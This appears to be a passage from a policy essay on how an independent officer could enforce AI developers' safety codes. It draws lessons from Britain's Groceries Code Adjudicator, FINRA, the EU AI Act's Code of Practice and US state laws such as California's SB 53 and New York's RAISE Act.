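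In February 2004 the Office of Fair Trading published a review of the code. Between 80% and 85% of the suppliers who responded thought the code had changed nothing, and 73% reported a fear of complaining, according to Hansard (2004). The sample was small, with NS Packaging counting 51 responses, 35 of them from trade associations. Suppliers were so afraid of being identified that nearly all their evidence was anecdotal, and the Office could not draw firm conclusions about how the supermarkets behaved. It decided to examine a sample of the four supermarkets' records itself.

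The Competition Commission, which then carried out Britain's in-depth competition inquiries, began a wider investigation in 2006. Two years later it concluded that some large retailers were passing excessive risks and unexpected costs to suppliers. It wrote a stronger code and asked the retailers to agree to an ombudsman to enforce it. Marks & Spencer, Waitrose and Aldi backed the idea, according to The Irish Times' *UK grocers' ombudsman sought*, but most retailers declined.

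The commission had no power to create the office, so in August 2009 it asked the government to do so. Competition Commission's *CC publishes code of practice and ombudsman recommentation* (2009) put the cost at about £5 million a year, less than 0.01% of the £70 billion value of retailers' grocery supplies. The commission's chairman regretted that the retailers had refused a voluntary agreement, which would have been the quickest way to get an ombudsman. A legal briefing on Mondaq pointed out that legislation could give the ombudsman stronger powers than the retailers would have accepted.

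The new code took effect in February 2010 and bound ten retailers. It required them to put its terms into every supply contract and to accept binding arbitration. It had no adjudicator for more than three years, until Parliament created the office in 2013.

### What the adjudicator can do

Retailers cannot choose whether the adjudicator has authority over them. Each year the Competition and Markets Authority, the commission's successor, considers whether to designate each retailer that sells more than £1 billion of groceries in Britain. It has designated 14 so far, including Amazon in 2022. An AI law could designate developers in a similar way, so that Meta or DeepSeek could not avoid the officer by declining to sign a code.

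The adjudicator can give advice and publish guidance on what the code means. If a supplier asks for arbitration, the adjudicator must arbitrate or appoint someone else to do it, and the award binds both sides. The adjudicator can also investigate without a complaint if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. Under the *Groceries Code Adjudicator Act 2013*, an adjudicator who finds a breach can make recommendations, order the retailer to publish information or impose a fine. The maximum fine is 1% of the retailer's UK turnover, and the retailer can appeal to the High Court.

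The Groceries Code Adjudicator gives retailers informal advice on following the code, but it does not tell suppliers whether a retailer has broken it. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026), giving such a view could compromise its impartiality if the dispute later came to arbitration or led to an investigation. An AI officer could likewise advise a developer on its own plans but not tell a rival or an employee how a complaint would turn out.

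Most problems never reach a formal investigation. The adjudicator first raises them with the retailer's code compliance officer, without naming the supplier. This officer is an employee who does not report to the buying team. The adjudicator may then ask for an internal inquiry and a report. In one case, Tesco introduced a fee for suppliers on each item it sold online. After the adjudicator intervened, Tesco confirmed that the fee was voluntary and that it would not penalise suppliers who did not pay.

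The adjudicator has a small staff, all on loan from public bodies, and lists high turnover among its main risks. The retailers paid a levy of £2.2 million in 2025–26, and the next year's levy is £3.5 million, partly because the office needed a £500,000 government loan. Under the 2013 Act, the adjudicator can recover an unpaid levy as a debt, so a retailer cannot deprive the office of funds by refusing to pay. However, a minister must consent to the levy, so the adjudicator depends on the government for its budget.

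Many retailers now like the arrangement that most of them had refused. In the government's 2025 review of the office, the retailers that responded mostly called its enforcement effective and proportionate, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Statutory Review of the Groceries Code Adjudicator* (2026). Retailers have an obvious interest in praising a regulator that rarely punishes them, but their response also suggests that companies may object to an officer in advance and then find the office tolerable.

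### Investigations of Tesco, Co-op and Amazon

The adjudicator has opened only three formal investigations. The first, into Tesco, began in February 2015. The adjudicator found that Tesco had unreasonably delayed payments to suppliers, often for long periods, partly by deducting money without their agreement. The Groceries Code Adjudicator's *GCA Investigation into Tesco plc* (2016) made five recommendations, one of which required Tesco to give suppliers at least 30 days to challenge a proposed deduction. The adjudicator did not find that Tesco had broken the rule against charging suppliers for better positions on the shelves.

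Tesco paid no fine because its conduct predated the adjudicator's power to impose one, as the law firm Gowling WLG explained. Parliament created the office in 2013, but the fining power did not take effect until April 2015. A law that supports an AI officer should bring in the penalties on the first day, because a developer could release several generations of models in two years.

In 2018 the adjudicator investigated Co-op. The 2019 report found that Co-op had stopped buying some products without reasonable notice and had introduced charges that suppliers had not properly agreed to. The adjudicator again made recommendations and did not impose a fine.

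The Groceries Code Adjudicator began investigating Amazon on 20 June 2025. It suspected that Amazon had delayed payments to suppliers since March 2022, when the company first came under the code, and had already warned Amazon that it might investigate. The investigation covers how Amazon records deliveries, handles deductions and uses settlements over deductions in commercial negotiations. The adjudicator has interviewed suppliers and received information from Amazon, and was still analysing the evidence in July 2026. In late November, 17 months after the investigation began, the adjudicator's website featured no outcome.

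The adjudicator has never fined a retailer. Critics, including charities and some MPs, told the government that the adjudicator relied too much on persuasion and should investigate more often. Supporters replied that the threat of an investigation was already changing how retailers behaved. Both could be right, because a threat can work even if it is rarely carried out, but may weaken if nobody ever sees that happen.

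The length of the Amazon case shows that legal powers do not guarantee a quick outcome. An officer who can demand documents still needs time to read them, and a company facing a large fine has more reason to contest every point. An AI officer would need the power to order temporary measures, such as keeping a model offline, before reaching a final decision.

### What the supplier survey can prove

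The best evidence that the adjudicator works comes from its annual survey of suppliers. The table gives the proportion who reported at least one problem covered by the code.

| Year | Suppliers reporting a problem |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 79% |
| 2022 | 35% |
| 2023 | 36% |
| 2024 | 33% |
| 2025 | 30% |
| 2026 | 32% |

The survey has asked largely the same questions since 2014, and the 2026 edition drew 2,689 responses. A fall from 79% to 32% is too large to dismiss as noise. The survey also shows which problems are getting worse. For example, 14% of suppliers reported late payments in 2026, up from 11% the year before.

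The survey evidence cannot show how much of the improvement the adjudicator caused. The first survey took place after the office had opened, so nobody knows whether complaints were already falling. There is also no comparison group of similar retailers that had the same code but no adjudicator. Retailers may have improved because they had more time to learn the code, or because they wanted to keep good suppliers.

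The suppliers who answer the survey may not be typical. A company that lost its supermarket contract and closed cannot fill in next year's survey, and one that fears being identified may not want to. Retailers also encourage their own suppliers to take part. Changes in the list of retailers affect the results too. The adjudicator attributed the small rise in 2023 to Amazon's first inclusion.

The survey also does not measure compliance directly. In 2026, on average, 92% of suppliers said that a given retailer mostly or consistently followed the code, although nearly a third had experienced a problem with at least one retailer. Both figures can be true, because a supplier can think well of a retailer that paid one invoice late, but a retailer would prefer to quote the 92%.

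Amazon's ratings show how hard it is to credit any single measure. The share of its suppliers who thought it mostly or consistently followed the code rose from 47% in 2024 to 66% in 2025, before the investigation opened, and then only to 69% in 2026. The earlier warnings may have improved compliance more than the investigation did, or Amazon may have been getting used to the rules.

Some suppliers also still fear reporting retailers after 13 years of legal protection. The adjudicator must by law protect suppliers' anonymity, and in 2026 a record 60% said they would report a problem. Of the rest, 38% worried that the retailer would find out and that their business would suffer. An AI officer could sincerely promise employees confidentiality and still hear from only some of those with something to report.

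The survey would still be worth copying. An AI officer could anonymously ask safety staff at every signatory whether their company ran the tests it had promised and whether managers punished people who objected. The first survey should run before the office opens, to provide the baseline that the groceries survey lacks. The results should not affect what a company pays. According to the Groceries Code Adjudicator, since 2026 the groceries survey has helped determine how the levy varies between retailers. This gives retailers a financial reason to care how their suppliers answer.

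### What FINRA has that a voluntary body lacks

FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokers, is closer to what Hassabis and Thomas have in mind, because it does most of the enforcement under a government agency. It supervises more than 3,000 firms. Membership is compulsory for most brokers, so a firm that resigned over an investigation would have to give up most of its business.

That gives FINRA great power to obtain evidence. Under its Rule 8210, it can demand documents and testimony from member firms and the people who work for them. A broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. FINRA does not need a court order to make this threat, and brokers generally cannot rely on the constitutional right to silence, because courts have treated FINRA as a private body. Thomas suggests a law creating an AI equivalent could give people under investigation more protection.

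Member firms' fees provide most of FINRA's budget, which Thomas puts at $1.3 billion. FINRA inspects firms, investigates suspected breaches and can impose fines, order compensation, or suspend or permanently bar a firm or broker. Someone who loses a case can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises FINRA, and finally to a federal court.

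The SEC also supervises how FINRA writes its rules. FINRA can introduce minor changes immediately, but the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. Larger changes need public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A similar system would suit AI fairly well. Within days, an officer could update a list of dangerous abilities to test for, but a new duty to delay releases would need a public authority's approval.

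| | FINRA | Groceries Code Adjudicator | Voluntary AI officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Most firms that trade securities for the public | Retailers that a public authority designates | Companies that sign |
| If someone withholds evidence | They can lose the right to work in the industry | They can face prosecution | The officer can publish the refusal or go to arbitration |
| If a company will not pay | It can lose its membership | The adjudicator can recover the levy as a debt | The officer can sue under the contract |
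| Toughest penalty | A permanent ban | A fine of 1% of UK turnover | Whatever the company agreed to |
| Who supervises the enforcer | The SEC and the courts | Ministers, Parliament and the courts | Whoever the code names |

A voluntary body would lack FINRA's control over whether a company can do business, even if its rules and investigators were just as good. If OpenAI left the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI during an investigation, it could keep selling the same models to the same customers.

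If the law gave a private officer the power to take an AI model off the market, a public agency would need to supervise that power. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA, a private body, from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought Alpine would likely succeed in arguing that a private body cannot put a firm out of business without government review. An officer whose powers came from contracts with the companies would be freer to act alone, because the companies would have consented.

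FINRA has also missed serious wrongdoing. Thomas notes that it created an office for whistleblowers after Bernie Madoff was exposed for defrauding investors of billions of dollars. He thinks an AI body with about a dozen members could watch them more closely. However, a dozen very rich companies could also put more pressure on their regulator than FINRA's 3,000 mostly small brokers can. Thomas accepts this and recommends a strong independent presence on the board and a supervising agency willing to intervene.

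### The European Union's code

The EU has combined a voluntary code with binding duties. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required companies that make general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Companies that make the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a detailed way to meet these duties.

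OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. But Meta must still obey the act and show by other means that it does. A developer therefore gains much less by refusing to sign this code than by refusing to sign a purely voluntary one.

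The code is also more precise than earlier ones. For example, signatories commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the theft of its weights, within five days of learning of it. They must also have outsiders evaluate their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. There are few qualified evaluators, so the second exception could become important.

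The European Commission enforces the act through its AI Office, which has had its full powers over these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. As of early December 2026, the commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these powers, which is unsurprising after only four months.

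A fine of 3% of worldwide revenue could deter even a very large developer. If its revenue were $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, more than twice the penalty needed to deter the skipped tests in the earlier example. The British groceries formula would work badly for AI, because it counts only UK turnover. If the developer earned $2 billion in Britain, the maximum fine would be $20 million.

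The AI Office does not replace an independent officer. It enforces the act's duties, so it might have no reason to pursue a company that broke a promise going beyond them. The office's staff also work for the commission, which has its own political and trade interests. But the act lets the commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. The commission could appoint an officer's specialists, and a company could not lawfully refuse them access, though they could use it only for the commission's evaluation.

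### American laws an officer could use

No American law creates an officer to enforce AI codes of conduct, but three states have passed laws that could help such an officer, and a bill in Congress would go further.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties | How it could help an officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework |
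| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Faster notice of incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Regular evidence that does not depend on a complaint |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | A bill, drafted in July 2026 | Annual audits, and assessments by licensed verifiers | Federal standards for those who check developers |

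California's SB 53 may be the most useful law at present. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and it bans materially false statements about whether they are following it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a code's signatories wrote its main safety promises into their frameworks, breaking a promise could also break state law. The officer could then send the finding and evidence to the attorney general.

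The law's other protections, including those for whistleblowers, cover only part of what an officer would do. The penalty is far too small to deter a developer that would gain $200 million by skipping tests. Companies could also respond by making their frameworks vaguer.

New York has already opened registration for the developers that its law will cover, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, as in California. Incident reports go to the state, so a code should require signatories to send the officer a copy at the same time. Logs and memories are more likely to be intact within 72 hours than after two weeks.

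The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An officer could use the audits to decide where to look, and could compare them across companies if the code gave the officer the right to see them in full. Even if an auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, the officer would still have to decide whether the company kept the promises it and its rivals made under the code.

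The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would create duties for developers of two sizes. "Large" developers are those that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. They would have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, but the bill would not otherwise stop a developer from choosing and paying its own auditor.

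Independent verification organisations would assess "very large" developers, meaning those that over three years took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license these verifiers and could revoke a licence if models they had approved turned out to be too dangerous. A verifier could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored, which would give verifiers a good reason to record the problems they find.

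An officer's organisation could apply for a licence, but would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and disclose its funding. A levy on developers might make independence difficult to prove. It would probably be simpler for the officer to remain separate and use the verifiers' reports as evidence.

Other parts of the bill would settle questions that this kind of officer would otherwise have to answer alone. The under secretary would write criteria for when a model has changed enough to require a new risk assessment, a question close to that of when more training makes a model "new". The under secretary could also set standards for how companies justify redactions.

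The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the under secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, some dangerous models could fall below the threshold. A code could still cover them by basing its scope on what a model can do.

The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have become law, and its text may change. Congress could override state laws, and Thomas expects the technology industry to seek this in return for accepting federal rules. A code that relied on SB 53 for its penalties should therefore also have penalties in its own contracts.

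### Would a private officer delay a law or prepare for one?

Opponents of voluntary enforcement fear that companies would cite the officer as a reason to reject any proposed law. Supporters expect the officer to show lawmakers which rules work and where voluntary powers fall short. The history of supermarkets offers evidence for both views.

In March 2002 a member of Parliament asked the government whether it planned an independent regulator for supermarkets. Margaret Beckett, the minister responsible for food, said it did not and described the new code, which included independent dispute resolution. Parliament did not create the adjudicator for another 11 years. The code may have reduced the pressure for a regulator, although nobody can tell whether the government would have created one in 2002 without it.

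But the weak code also helped produce the stronger one. The Competition Commission based its 2009 code on the earlier text and changed the parts that had failed. It extended the code to more retailers, banned retrospective changes to supply terms and made arbitration compulsory. Suppliers had been afraid to complain, which showed why someone needed the power to investigate without relying on their complaints.

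The retailers probably ended up with a tougher office because they refused the ombudsman in 2009. If they had accepted, suppliers might have had help several years earlier, but ministers would have had less reason to pass a law with fines. AI developers face a similar choice. They have a reason to accept an officer now, since they might avoid a stricter regulator later. Critics therefore have reason to be suspicious if developers agree.

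Canada's grocery code shows that the threat of a law can also produce a private office. The code is voluntary and has an independent dispute process but no statutory penalties. Loblaw and Walmart refused to join until members of Parliament threatened in 2024 to make it compulsory. By January 2026, when the code took full effect, the country's five largest grocers had all registered, according to Gnowit's *Grocery Code of Conduct Canada*. It is too early to say whether they will obey a decision they dislike now that the threat has faded.

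There are some signs that voluntary promises by AI developers have prepared the way for laws. After developers promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, California and New York passed laws requiring large developers to do so. Lawmakers could ask for frameworks more easily because several companies had already written them. Congress, however, has passed no comparable law more than three years after the White House presented its 2023 commitments as a first step towards legislation. It has also failed for many years to pass a general privacy law, so the commitments may not be the reason.

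Whether an officer delays legislation probably depends most on what the officer publishes. Companies could claim that the problem was under control if a private office kept its findings secret, but publishing every refusal to cooperate would give lawmakers a list of the powers the office lacked. The code could require the officer to send legislators this list each year. The code could also expire after three years unless an outside review found that it was working, so that signatories could not keep citing an ineffective officer indefinitely as an argument against a law.
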